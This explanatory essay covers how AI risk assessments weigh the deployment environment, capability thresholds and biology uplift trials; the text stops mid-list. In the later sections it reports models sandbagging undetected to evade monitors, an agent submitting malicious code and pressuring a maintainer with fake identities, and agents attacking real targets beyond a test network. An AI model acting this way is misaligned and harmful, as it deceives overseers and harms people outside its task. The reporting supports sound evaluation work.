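# How AI risk assessments account for the conditions a model is released into

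## What a risk assessment is made of

An AI risk assessment estimates how likely a model is to contribute to harm and how bad that harm would be. Developers use these assessments to decide whether to release a model and on what terms, and laws in the European Union and California now require them from the largest developers. Most of the effort goes into testing the model, although many of the factors that determine the harm lie outside it.

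Suppose a developer releases the same model in two countries on the same day, at the same price and with the same filters. In the first country, hospitals and banks patch their software within days, and a national team helps victims of cyberattacks recover. In the second, hospitals run software that is years out of date and have nobody to call after an attack. Criminals in both countries can get the same help from the model, but the risk is higher in the second because attacks there are more likely to succeed and harder to recover from.

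### The basic terms

A *hazard* is a source of danger. In AI risk assessment it is usually a capability, such as skill at finding flaws in software. The word comes from the study of disasters. *Hazard*, an entry in the glossary of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), covers any process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause injury, damage or disruption, but expressly excludes armed conflict. An AI assessment can hardly exclude it, since a war changes who wants to attack whom. AI assessments therefore treat conflict as part of the *deployment environment*, which consists of the actors, institutions, economy, infrastructure and conflicts around a model in use.

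*Exposure* means the people and systems that a hazard can reach. UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017) defines it by location, so it would include the people and buildings in a flood-prone area, for example. A hospital's exposure to a cyberattack depends less on its location than on whether its network connects to the internet.

*Vulnerability* means the conditions that make those people and systems likely to suffer harm once the hazard reaches them. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) lists physical, social, economic and environmental conditions. In computer security, the word has a narrower meaning, a flaw that a malicious actor could exploit. The glossary of Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses this narrower meaning. An unpatched server is a vulnerability in both senses, while a shortage of nurses is one only in the broader sense. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues'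 *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes country indicators for vulnerability and two further conditions: *coping capacity*, the resources for responding immediately after a shock, and *adaptive capacity*, the policies and investments that reduce harm over the longer run.

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of *likelihood*, the chance that a harm occurs, and *severity*, how bad the harm is (*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, 2026). The international standard ISO 31000 instead defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects, which suits a company asking whether it will meet its own goals. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) prefer the first definition because much of the harm from AI would fall on people outside the company that built it.

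Severity depends on who bears the loss. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) compares how a disaster that costs $200 billion would affect the United Kingdom and Kenya. The loss is about 6% of the United Kingdom's annual output, and the government could cover it from reserves, insurance and borrowing. It is about 150% of Kenya's annual output, and Kenya has only $10 billion in foreign reserves, so recovery would probably take an international bailout lasting decades. Anthropic and OpenAI both define severe economic harm as hundreds of billions of dollars, which is more than Kenya produces in a year. Ireri and colleagues propose a threshold of 5% of a country's GDP instead. The exact figure is debatable, since the British loss would also exceed it, but a percentage threshold can include losses that are catastrophic for a small economy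 and too small to meet the dollar threshold.

A *threat model* is a structured account of who or what could cause harm, by which steps, and against which target. For the hospital, it might describe a criminal gang that breaks into the network and locks the patient records for ransom. A *risk model* is a threat model whose steps carry estimates of likelihood and severity. Touzet and colleagues, who reserve "threat modelling" for cases with a deliberate adversary, argue that scenarios and estimates should be used together. Without scenarios, an assessment leaves out whole routes to harm, and decision-makers need the estimates to weigh one danger against another.

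An AI model is a trained program, distinct from all of the above, and is only one part of the *system* that people use. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A filter that blocks dangerous requests is part of the system, as is scaffolding, the extra software that lets a model plan, use tools and act over many steps. Because the same model can be fairly safe in one product and dangerous in another, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) treat the whole system as the thing to assess in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

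### One hazard in different places: the malaria campaign

In 1955 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), approved a campaign to eradicate malaria. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) describes a single standard plan. Teams would spray the inside walls of every house with DDT or another approved insecticide, moving through fixed phases on a fixed schedule. International money went only to countries that accepted the plan, and WHO's experts discouraged local changes to it.

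The plan worked in countries that had, or could build, the services to carry it out. *The Global Health System* credits the campaign with considerable success in 25 countries, most of them islands or relatively rich, along with a few poor countries that had good health infrastructure. Elsewhere malaria persisted or came back. Progress slowed after 1966, and in 1969 the Assembly conceded that some countries could not eradicate the disease in the short term.

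Ireri and colleagues, who date the malaria eradication campaign from 1955 to 1966, read it as a case of one hazard meeting different vulnerabilities and exposures. Across much of Africa, weak health services had to treat existing patients while funds went to eradication, and malaria was present over very large areas. In their view, the planners concentrated on the hazard when the harm came from hazard, vulnerability and exposure together.

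The countries that WHO certified as free of malaria "were not highly malarious" to begin with, according to Nájera and colleagues, so they differed from other countries in hazard as well as vulnerability. The campaign also left out much of sub-Saharan Africa from the start, so it could not have failed there. Sri Lanka offers a better comparison because we can compare the same country at different times. Malariologists trained there because its programme was a model for others. Between 1963 and 1967 conditions deteriorated, the surveillance system did not react, and a large epidemic followed in 1968–1969. Thirty years of records had already shown that epidemics returned periodically, but the country had lost its ability to detect the danger in time.

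AI developers risk repeating the planners' mistake. Their safety frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of tested ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that capabilities are "only the source of risk", and that capability tests often miss how attackers behave, which targets they choose and how the harm occurs.

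### The arithmetic of expected harm

For deliberate misuse, Murray and colleagues split the harm into four factors, which multiply together:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

*Marginal risk* is the harm with the model minus the *baseline*, which is the harm without it. *Uplift* is the improvement that the model gives an actor relative to the baseline.

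These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. In the well-defended country, 1,000 actors each make 2 attempts a year, for a total of 2,000. If 1% succeed and each success costs $100,000, the annual cost is $2 million. Releasing the model doubles the chance of success. The poorly defended country has the same number of actors making the same number of attempts, but 4% succeed even without the model.

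| | Well-defended country | Poorly defended country |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Success without the model | 1% | 4% |
| Yearly harm without the model | $2 million | $8 million |
| Success with the model | 2% | 8% |
| Yearly harm with the model | $4 million | $16 million |
| Marginal risk | $2 million | $8 million |

The model adds four times as much harm in the less-defended country, assuming it doubles attackers' chance of success in both. There is reason to expect something like this, because an attack usually has several steps that must all work, so its overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If attackers complete their preparations half the time, then get past the defences 2% of the time in the well-defended country and 8% in the other, their overall success rates are the 1% and 4% in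 the table. A model that makes the preparations certain to succeed doubles both rates.

But a model could instead add one percentage point to attackers' success rate in each country, and then the marginal risk would be $2 million in both. We need evidence to tell which pattern holds. No model can double the success rate where attackers already succeed 60% of the time.

### What belongs to the model and what to the environment

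All four baseline numbers describe the environment. The number of actors depends on crime, policing and conflict, and the number of attempts depends on how much time and money those actors have. The probability of success depends on their skill and the defences they face. Damage depends on what the victims have to lose and how soon help arrives.

The model's contribution is the change it makes to these numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes efficacy uplift (attacks succeed more often), volume uplift (attackers launch more of them) and target uplift (attackers can go after larger, richer or better-defended victims). Murray and colleagues add that access to a model may encourage less skilled people to attempt attacks, which raises the number of actors. The uplift also depends partly on who the local attackers are, because a novice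 may gain a great deal from advice that an expert already knows.

Because the factors multiply, changes to them compound. If the model doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, yearly harm in the well-defended country rises from $2 million to $8 million, a marginal risk of $6 million. Either change alone would add only $2 million, so a test of the success rate alone would miss two thirds of the marginal risk.

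Risk also depends on the developer's choice of release terms. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) represents these terms as a multiplier on the harm that occurs with AI. The multiplier is 1 for access through a public programming interface and lower for restricted access. It can exceed 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights, since anyone can then copy the model, retrain it and remove the safeguards. The paper calls this a simplifying assumption, and its values are illustrative. The effect of release terms also varies by place. In the invented example, restrictions that halved the added harm would save $1 million a year in the well-defended country and $4 million in the poorly defended one.

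### Where the formula can mislead

"Without the model" can mean two things. Murray and colleagues measure from a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* measures from the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. If a competitor's public model already doubles attackers' success, a new model of equal ability adds $2 million in the well-defended country by the first standard and nothing by the second. Comparison with existing models isolates the effect of a single release, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to release a model. But it can also hide a trend, because ten successive models that each raise attackers' success by 10% look harmless one at a time, yet together multiply it by about 2.6.

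The factors also influence one another. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a coarser formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, and warns that it is a heuristic, because attackers adapt and weaknesses shift in response to defences. If the 8% success rate in the poorly defended country attracts 500 more criminals, yearly harm there rises from $16 million to $24 million with no further change in the model.

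Finally, expected harm is an average. Twenty thefts of $100,000 a year and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $2 billion disaster both have an expected harm of $2 million a year, but a government would prepare for them very differently. Murray and colleagues therefore aim to estimate the probabilities of a range of outcomes, such as the chance that yearly losses exceed a given sum.

Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on best practice in AI risk modelling, and the existing methods assess different things. Static tests measure whether a model can perform tasks thought necessary for severe harm. Uplift studies measure how much better people do with the model than without it. Scenario models are meant to estimate all four factors and the harm they produce together, while conditional forecasts estimate how much harm to expect if models reach a given capability under given safeguards.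 Sociotechnical evaluation examines what happens when particular users and organisations work with a system. Country indicators measure a country's vulnerability and its capacity to cope and adapt. In EU law, systemic-risk assessment concerns large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, while in risk research it traces harm that spreads through connected systems.

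## Static tests for dangerous capabilities

A static test gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. The tasks might be questions about virology, a faulty laboratory protocol to correct, or a practice network to break into. They stay the same wherever the developer plans to release the model. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' safety policies and found that nine set capability thresholds. Static tests supply much of the evidence on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

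### From threat model to safeguards

The tests are part of an if-then procedure, in which a developer states in advance what safeguards it will add if a model turns out to have a particular capability. The procedure starts from a threat model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. An area qualifies only if OpenAI can identify a plausible way it could lead to severe harm and can measure the capability involved. The harm must also be something older tools alone could not cause, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

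Specialists then look for a bottleneck, a step that currently stops most people who would attempt the attack. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account by the industry body Frontier Model Forum of its members' practice, uses laboratory skill as an example. If novices fail because they cannot do the practical work, the developer needs to know whether a model could coach them through it.

Developers can't ask people to make a weapon, so they build proxy tasks that draw on the same skills. For laboratory work, the model might look for errors in a protocol. For hacking, a common proxy is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a practice server and retrieve hidden text.

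Next the testers try to draw out the model's best performance, which the field calls *elicitation*. A model may refuse a task it can do, so OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available scaffolding. If the company intends to publish the weights, testers may also retrain the model, as attackers could. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

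Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold takes judgement as well as test scores. OpenAI sets pass marks for its automated tests in advance. If the results are unclear, it can add slower "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. An internal committee reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders. A model that reaches the *High* threshold needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches *Critical*, the next level up, needs them during development too.

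OpenAI's model Astra went through the whole procedure in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could no longer rule out the Critical level for hacking. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI's later *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Its training data might have included the answers, so OpenAI built a second benchmark from 20 more recent flaws. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating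 system.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later. By then it had isolated its test environments, added monitoring and limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. In tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, before confirming the rating, OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new controls.

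All of this evidence concerns the model and the safeguards around it. The announcement has no estimate of how many criminals would try to use Astra or how many hospitals run software it could break into.

### What the thresholds assume about the world

As worded, capability thresholds depend on facts about people and their defences as well as on the model. The table gives four examples. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind wording is from the versions METR quoted in December 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

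| Threshold | What the model must do | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Novices would otherwise have every tool available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and deploy such weapons | A level of ability that these people have without the model |
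| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add "expected harm at severe scale" | Reference scenarios, and a baseline without generative AI |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | A normal standard of defence |

OpenAI's comparison with 2021 is the most explicit of these assumptions, and it is still current. The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI applied it to Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for compliance with Californian and European law, repeats the baseline. Using a fixed year helps because a series of small improvements cannot hide the total change.

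The disadvantage of a 2021 baseline is that novices can already get help from many models released since then, so a new model may easily meet the threshold while adding little to what is available. OpenAI takes other companies' models into account later, when it decides how strong its safeguards must be. The baseline also includes "unlimited access" to the older tools. Someone who had a poor internet connection and no scientific library in 2021 had a lower starting point, and might gain more from the same model.

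The cybersecurity threshold matters more for the two countries in the earlier example. Hospitals running software that is years out of date are not reasonably hardened targets, so a model that fails against hardened targets could still break into them. The lowest of OpenAI's three tiers for cyber risk includes models that give material help with known methods of attack, which are often enough against unpatched systems. A model in that tier could therefore pose a serious danger in the poorly defended country.

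Testing a model can't by itself show whether it meets Google DeepMind's threshold, because most of the factors in expected harm lie outside the model. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, hacking and loss of control, using sources such as market analyses and monitoring after release, but its tiers mostly describe what the model can do. The code of practice that accompanies the European AI Act encourages this. As METR quotes it, the code requires developers to define risk tiers by capability and lets them choose whether to include estimates of risk.

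### The framing and portability traps

Research on fairness in machine learning has named two mistakes that can affect static tests. The *framing trap* is testing a model's outputs apart from the social system that turns them into harm or prevents it. The *portability trap* is assuming that a result from one setting holds in another.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that benchmarks can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. They overstate the danger because they test isolated tasks and leave out obstacles such as restricted access to dangerous materials and specialised facilities. They can understate it when models are tested separately, because if one is good at ideas and another at practical detail, each may fail a test that an attacker using both would pass. Specialists can also pick the wrong bottleneck to test, so that a model fails the test but still helps attackers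 in another way.

How a developer frames a risk affects whether it measures that risk. OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, partly because many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It brought manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it describes its approach as exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is a reasonable view of what tests can do, but it also means risks that depend heavily on society get less scrutiny before release.

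Test results can go out of date as well as fail to carry over between places. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model can fail a test with today's tools and pass it with tools that appear later, and suggests giving results an expiry date. OpenAI reassesses a model when its deployment conditions change significantly, but its examples are all changes it makes itself, such as allowing users to retrain the model, publishing its weights or adding major features. They don't include outside events such as a war or the closure of a national cyber-response team, which could raise the risk just as much.

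A model has the same abilities in Nairobi as in London, but it is a mistake to assume that because its risk is acceptable in one place, it is acceptable in another. A developer that studied only the well-defended country in the earlier example would have no reason to expect the much larger harm in the other country.

### A framework that names the environment

In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation, published a framework that considers a model's deployment environment together with the threat source (who or what could cause the harm) and the enabling capability. Analysts use all three to identify "red lines", which are outcomes that society should not tolerate, and "yellow lines", which are scenarios that could lead to those outcomes. A model that crosses no line is in the green zone and can go into routine use. A model that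 crosses a yellow line requires stronger safeguards and controlled release. Crossing a red line means suspending development, deployment or both.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the framework to 18 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most belonged there for biology and chemistry. These models are now well behind the best available, so the method will likely stay relevant longer than the ratings.

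In the overview of its eleven experiments, the laboratory does not mention varying the environment, for example by testing one model under strong defences and again under weak ones. Each entry describes a task, such as capturing a flag or correcting a biological protocol, and the stated variation is in the models: small and large, open and proprietary, older and newer, with and without extended reasoning. The analysts do consider the environment when deciding where the lines should go.

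One experiment comes closer to release conditions by having several AI agents work together to defraud targets in a social system, so the result depends on more than the ability of a single model. It is also the only experiment without a rating. Shanghai AI Lab classes collusion as a systemic risk and explains that the relationship between capability and risk is not enough to assess it.

Testers could vary the environment simply by running the same model against a network last patched a week ago and one last patched two years ago, with and without a defender watching, and reporting the success rate for each combination. This would still be a simulation, but it would show whether the model multiplies attackers' success or adds a fixed amount to it.

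### The case for static tests

Static tests have advantages over methods that try to include the whole environment. They are cheap enough to repeat for every model, and different teams can run the same questions and compare the answers. These advantages matter more as releases speed up, and OpenAI gives faster releases as one reason for relying on automated tests and using deep dives to check them. A controlled trial with human participants gives more direct evidence of how much a model helps people, but the Frontier Model Forum considers such studies too expensive to run for every model.

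The tests can also come before release, when the developer can still decide whether and how to release the model. This matters because nobody can recall weights once they are published. For the worst harms, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, there may also be no useful data until the harm has happened.

Another argument for static tests is that a general-purpose model has no single environment. The same model may draft letters for a clinic in Nairobi and write software for a bank in London. Any environment the developer chose for its test would be wrong for most users, and conditions could change within months. On this view, the developer should measure the capabilities the model has wherever it is used, and leave governments and customers to combine the results with what they know about their own defences. This division of labour is sensible, provided that someone actually combines the two.

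The best argument for using capability as a stand-in for risk is that when every step of an attack has to work, a step that nobody can complete stops the whole attack, however weak the defences are elsewhere. If novices cannot do the laboratory work an attack requires, even with the model's help, they cannot carry out that attack in any country. The Frontier Model Forum relies on this reasoning when it proposes to show that "key bottlenecks would remain in place even if a model were widely shared". The developer needs to know that the bottleneck is real and that the test measures it, but does not need to know anything about the country.

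Comparisons between models work similarly. If a new model scores below an existing one on every relevant test, and the developer releases it on the same terms, it should add no more harm than the existing model would in the same place, however well defended that place is. But a model with lower scores might still add more harm if it has a new ability that the tests miss, such as operating a computer.

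Both arguments depend on the model doing badly. A low score can rule out a route to harm, but a high score shows only that one obstacle may be gone, and the amount of harm then depends on the other obstacles. OpenAI similarly notes that passing some of its tests does not establish that a model has reached a threshold. The case for capability as a stand-in therefore weakens as models improve. For a model like Astra, which had a perfect score on one benchmark and broke through hardened software, the amount of harm that would follow depends mostly on the conditions it is released into.

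Low scores are also becoming harder to trust. They are evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the model performed as well as it could, and a model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could sandbag without being detected. This does not show that Astra would sandbag on its own, and OpenAI found it better behaved overall than its predecessor. Still, a developer that wants to rule out a capability now has to show that the model could not have hidden it.

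### The limits of realism

Testers can make a task more realistic by giving the model the resources a human attacker would have. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks, according to its *Incident Report*. It gave the models internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability.

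In ten of the runs, an agent went beyond the simulated network and acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm. The agents used a connection that AISI had deliberately left open, so they had not broken out of their secure environment.

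The attack failed because the maintainer did not accept the code. UK AISI acknowledges that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. A more trusting or overworked maintainer might have accepted the code, even with no change in the model's capability.

Access to the real internet also made the test less repeatable. One agent left messages, accounts and files on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond its task to solve the challenge, although other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. Ten in 122 is therefore a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, and AISI does not offer it as one.

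Results for a single model can differ widely between tests. GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised action in one of 35 runs at AISI, or about 3%. In a simulation that OpenAI built from the hardest tasks in another hacking evaluation, with decoy targets within reach, Sol went after the decoys 56% of the time. The two tests counted different things under different conditions, so neither figure is wrong, but an assessor who saw only the first would have a very different impression of the model from one who saw only the second.

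AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access, and is adding controls on what agents can reach and monitoring that can stop agents during a run. Safer tests will probably involve more simulation, so it matters whether a model behaves the same way when it believes its surroundings are fake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the scene may not be real.

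## Uplift studies

A static test measures what a model can do by itself, but a person who wants to misuse the model also has to understand its answers and act on them. Uplift studies therefore test people as they use the model. Most published studies are about biology, where the worry is that a model could lead untrained people through laboratory work that normally takes years to learn.

### How a controlled trial works

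Researchers divide participants at random into two groups. One group gets AI models as well as ordinary tools such as search engines, while the other gets only the ordinary tools. Both groups attempt the same task, and the researchers compare the results:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with the comparison tools

Some studies report a ratio instead. If success rises from 5% to 10%, the uplift is five percentage points and the ratio is 2.

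Random assignment lets researchers attribute the difference to the model. People who choose to use AI may be more skilled or more determined than people who don't, and comparing users with non-users would count those advantages as uplift. Researchers usually keep participants in the AI group for the analysis even if they hardly use the models, so the trial measures the effect of having access. That suits a release decision, because a developer controls who has access to a model but not how well people use it.

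The result of an uplift study depends on the conditions the researchers choose. Beginners have more to learn from a model than experts do, but they may not know what to ask it. Participants' skill with AI also affects the result. Specialists interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, noted that participants often use the models less than researchers expect. Most thought that a trial measuring a model's maximum effect should train its participants or recruit people who already know the tools. More time gives all participants more chances to recover from mistakes, and better equipment can remove obstacles that a real attacker would face. If researchers switch off the model's safeguards, the result applies to an attacker who has found a way around them.

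If people in a trial's comparison group secretly use AI, the two groups become more alike and the uplift looks smaller than it is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this problem along with model updates in the middle of a study, and recommends using the same model version throughout. It also finds that organisations mean different things by "uplift". RAND, a research institute, includes any improvement in human performance from AI, while OpenAI has used the word for improvement from one model version to the next.

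### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran what was then the largest trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before being randomly assigned, 77 to the AI group and 76 to the internet group.

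Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The three core tasks, out of five, were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus.

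The AI group could use the leading models of mid-2025 from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with their safety filters off. The internet group had search engines, videos and online forums, and the researchers blocked AI tools on its devices and network. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers had registered the study's main outcome in advance.

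Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this good for the AI group about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

The individual tasks look a little better for AI, as Active Site's summary shows:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
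|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The largest gap was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a statistically significant difference. But that comparison excludes people who dropped out, so it loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

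Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. People had to complete each step of a task to reach the next, so an early lead tends to carry through to later steps, and the 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be. Under a statistical model that allows for this, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

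### How little the main result rules out

A null result, meaning one with no statistically significant difference, does not show that the models had no effect. The whole trial had only nine completions, and two more in the AI group would have put that group ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from the models cutting the chance of success by three quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

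The trial was too small because the work was harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Outside forecasters also underestimated the difficulty of the work. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 people before the results were known, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with good track records. The median prediction was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Only four of the 77 trial participants with AI succeeded, far too few to fit the 27% prediction. But the predicted ratio between the two rates, 2.25, is inside the trial's confidence interval. The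 trial is therefore stronger evidence that the forecasters underestimated the difficulty of the work than that they overestimated the models.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than a planned analysis, but it summarizes the results better than "no effect" does. A modest benefit is most likely, and a very large one is unlikely for the AI models and participants studied.

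Whether that conclusion will last depends on why the AI group failed. Laboratory work may need hands-on skill that text cannot teach, which would limit any chatbot. This fits with both groups rating YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Alternatively, the models may have given bad advice, in which case the conclusion may not hold for better models, which make fewer mistakes.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In the DNA task, 56 members of the AI group seemed to have chosen the right materials, but only 12 finished, which suggested that the bench work had stopped the rest. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate among people with a workable plan could therefore have been as high as 41%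 (12 of 29), compared with the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count. Some of the others might have failed at the bench even with a workable plan. Still, the models' advice was often wrong, and the researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

### Answering questions and doing the work

A study of computer-based tasks found a much larger effect with models from the same period. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with AI. On questions about practical problems in virology, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices and 22% for experts without it.

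This study, by researchers at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, reports as its headline figure that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. However, the confidence interval given with that figure, 2.63 to 6.87, is for a ratio of odds. The ratio of the two accuracy rates is closer to 3.4. Ten people from outside science and engineering answered the written questions, switching between AI and no AI in a fixed pattern. The study used random assignment only for the 47 people with technical backgrounds, who did the longer computing tasks.

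The gap between the two studies is most likely due to the difference in their tasks. A participant can earn full marks on a test by describing how to fix a failed experiment, but in a laboratory someone also has to carry out the fix. Better models cannot explain the gap, since both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Safeguards cannot explain it either, because they were off in the laboratory study and on in the computer study, where about 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past them.

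The computer study also provides evidence that uplift depends on the tools available to the comparison group. In one virology task, the researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper, and the advantage of AI disappeared, with the AI group scoring 53% and the internet group 58%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants who had the paper no longer needed to search for the right information. An error in the instructions makes this result less certain, but if their explanation is right, the same model would help someone with a good library less than someone without one.

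A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, had the opposite problem from Active Site's trial, because expert help made the task too easy to separate the groups with and without AI. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, with an expert helping anyone who got stuck. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 completed the procedure, against one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without, and a chemical test confirmed the protein for three and two people respectively.

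Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI. The larger trial shows the risk of this advice, which is that researchers learn very little if almost nobody can complete the task with AI either. They need a task that most people fail without the model but many could complete with it, and they may not know which task that is until they have run the trial. Scoring each step separately helps because some steps will be about the right difficulty.

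Researchers also disagree about how to interpret small trials. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people and settings vary too much for formal significance tests, and prefer detailed records of how participants use the model and where they go wrong. In an early version of their own pilot, for example, a version of ChatGPT with video and voice kept telling people to press red buttons that their equipment did not have. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead recommends a stricter significance threshold, P below 0.005, for claims of new effects. A strict threshold makes sense for a claim that AI helps, but it would be a poor rule for deciding that a model is safe, because the smaller the trial, the more easily a dangerous model would pass.

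### Marginal risk and the comparison group

The choice of comparison group decides what "without the model" means. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the marginal-risk approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), during a debate over whether developers should publish model weights. They objected that many studies showed a model could help with something dangerous without asking what people could already do. Their framework has six steps:

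1. Identify the threat, including who would act and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
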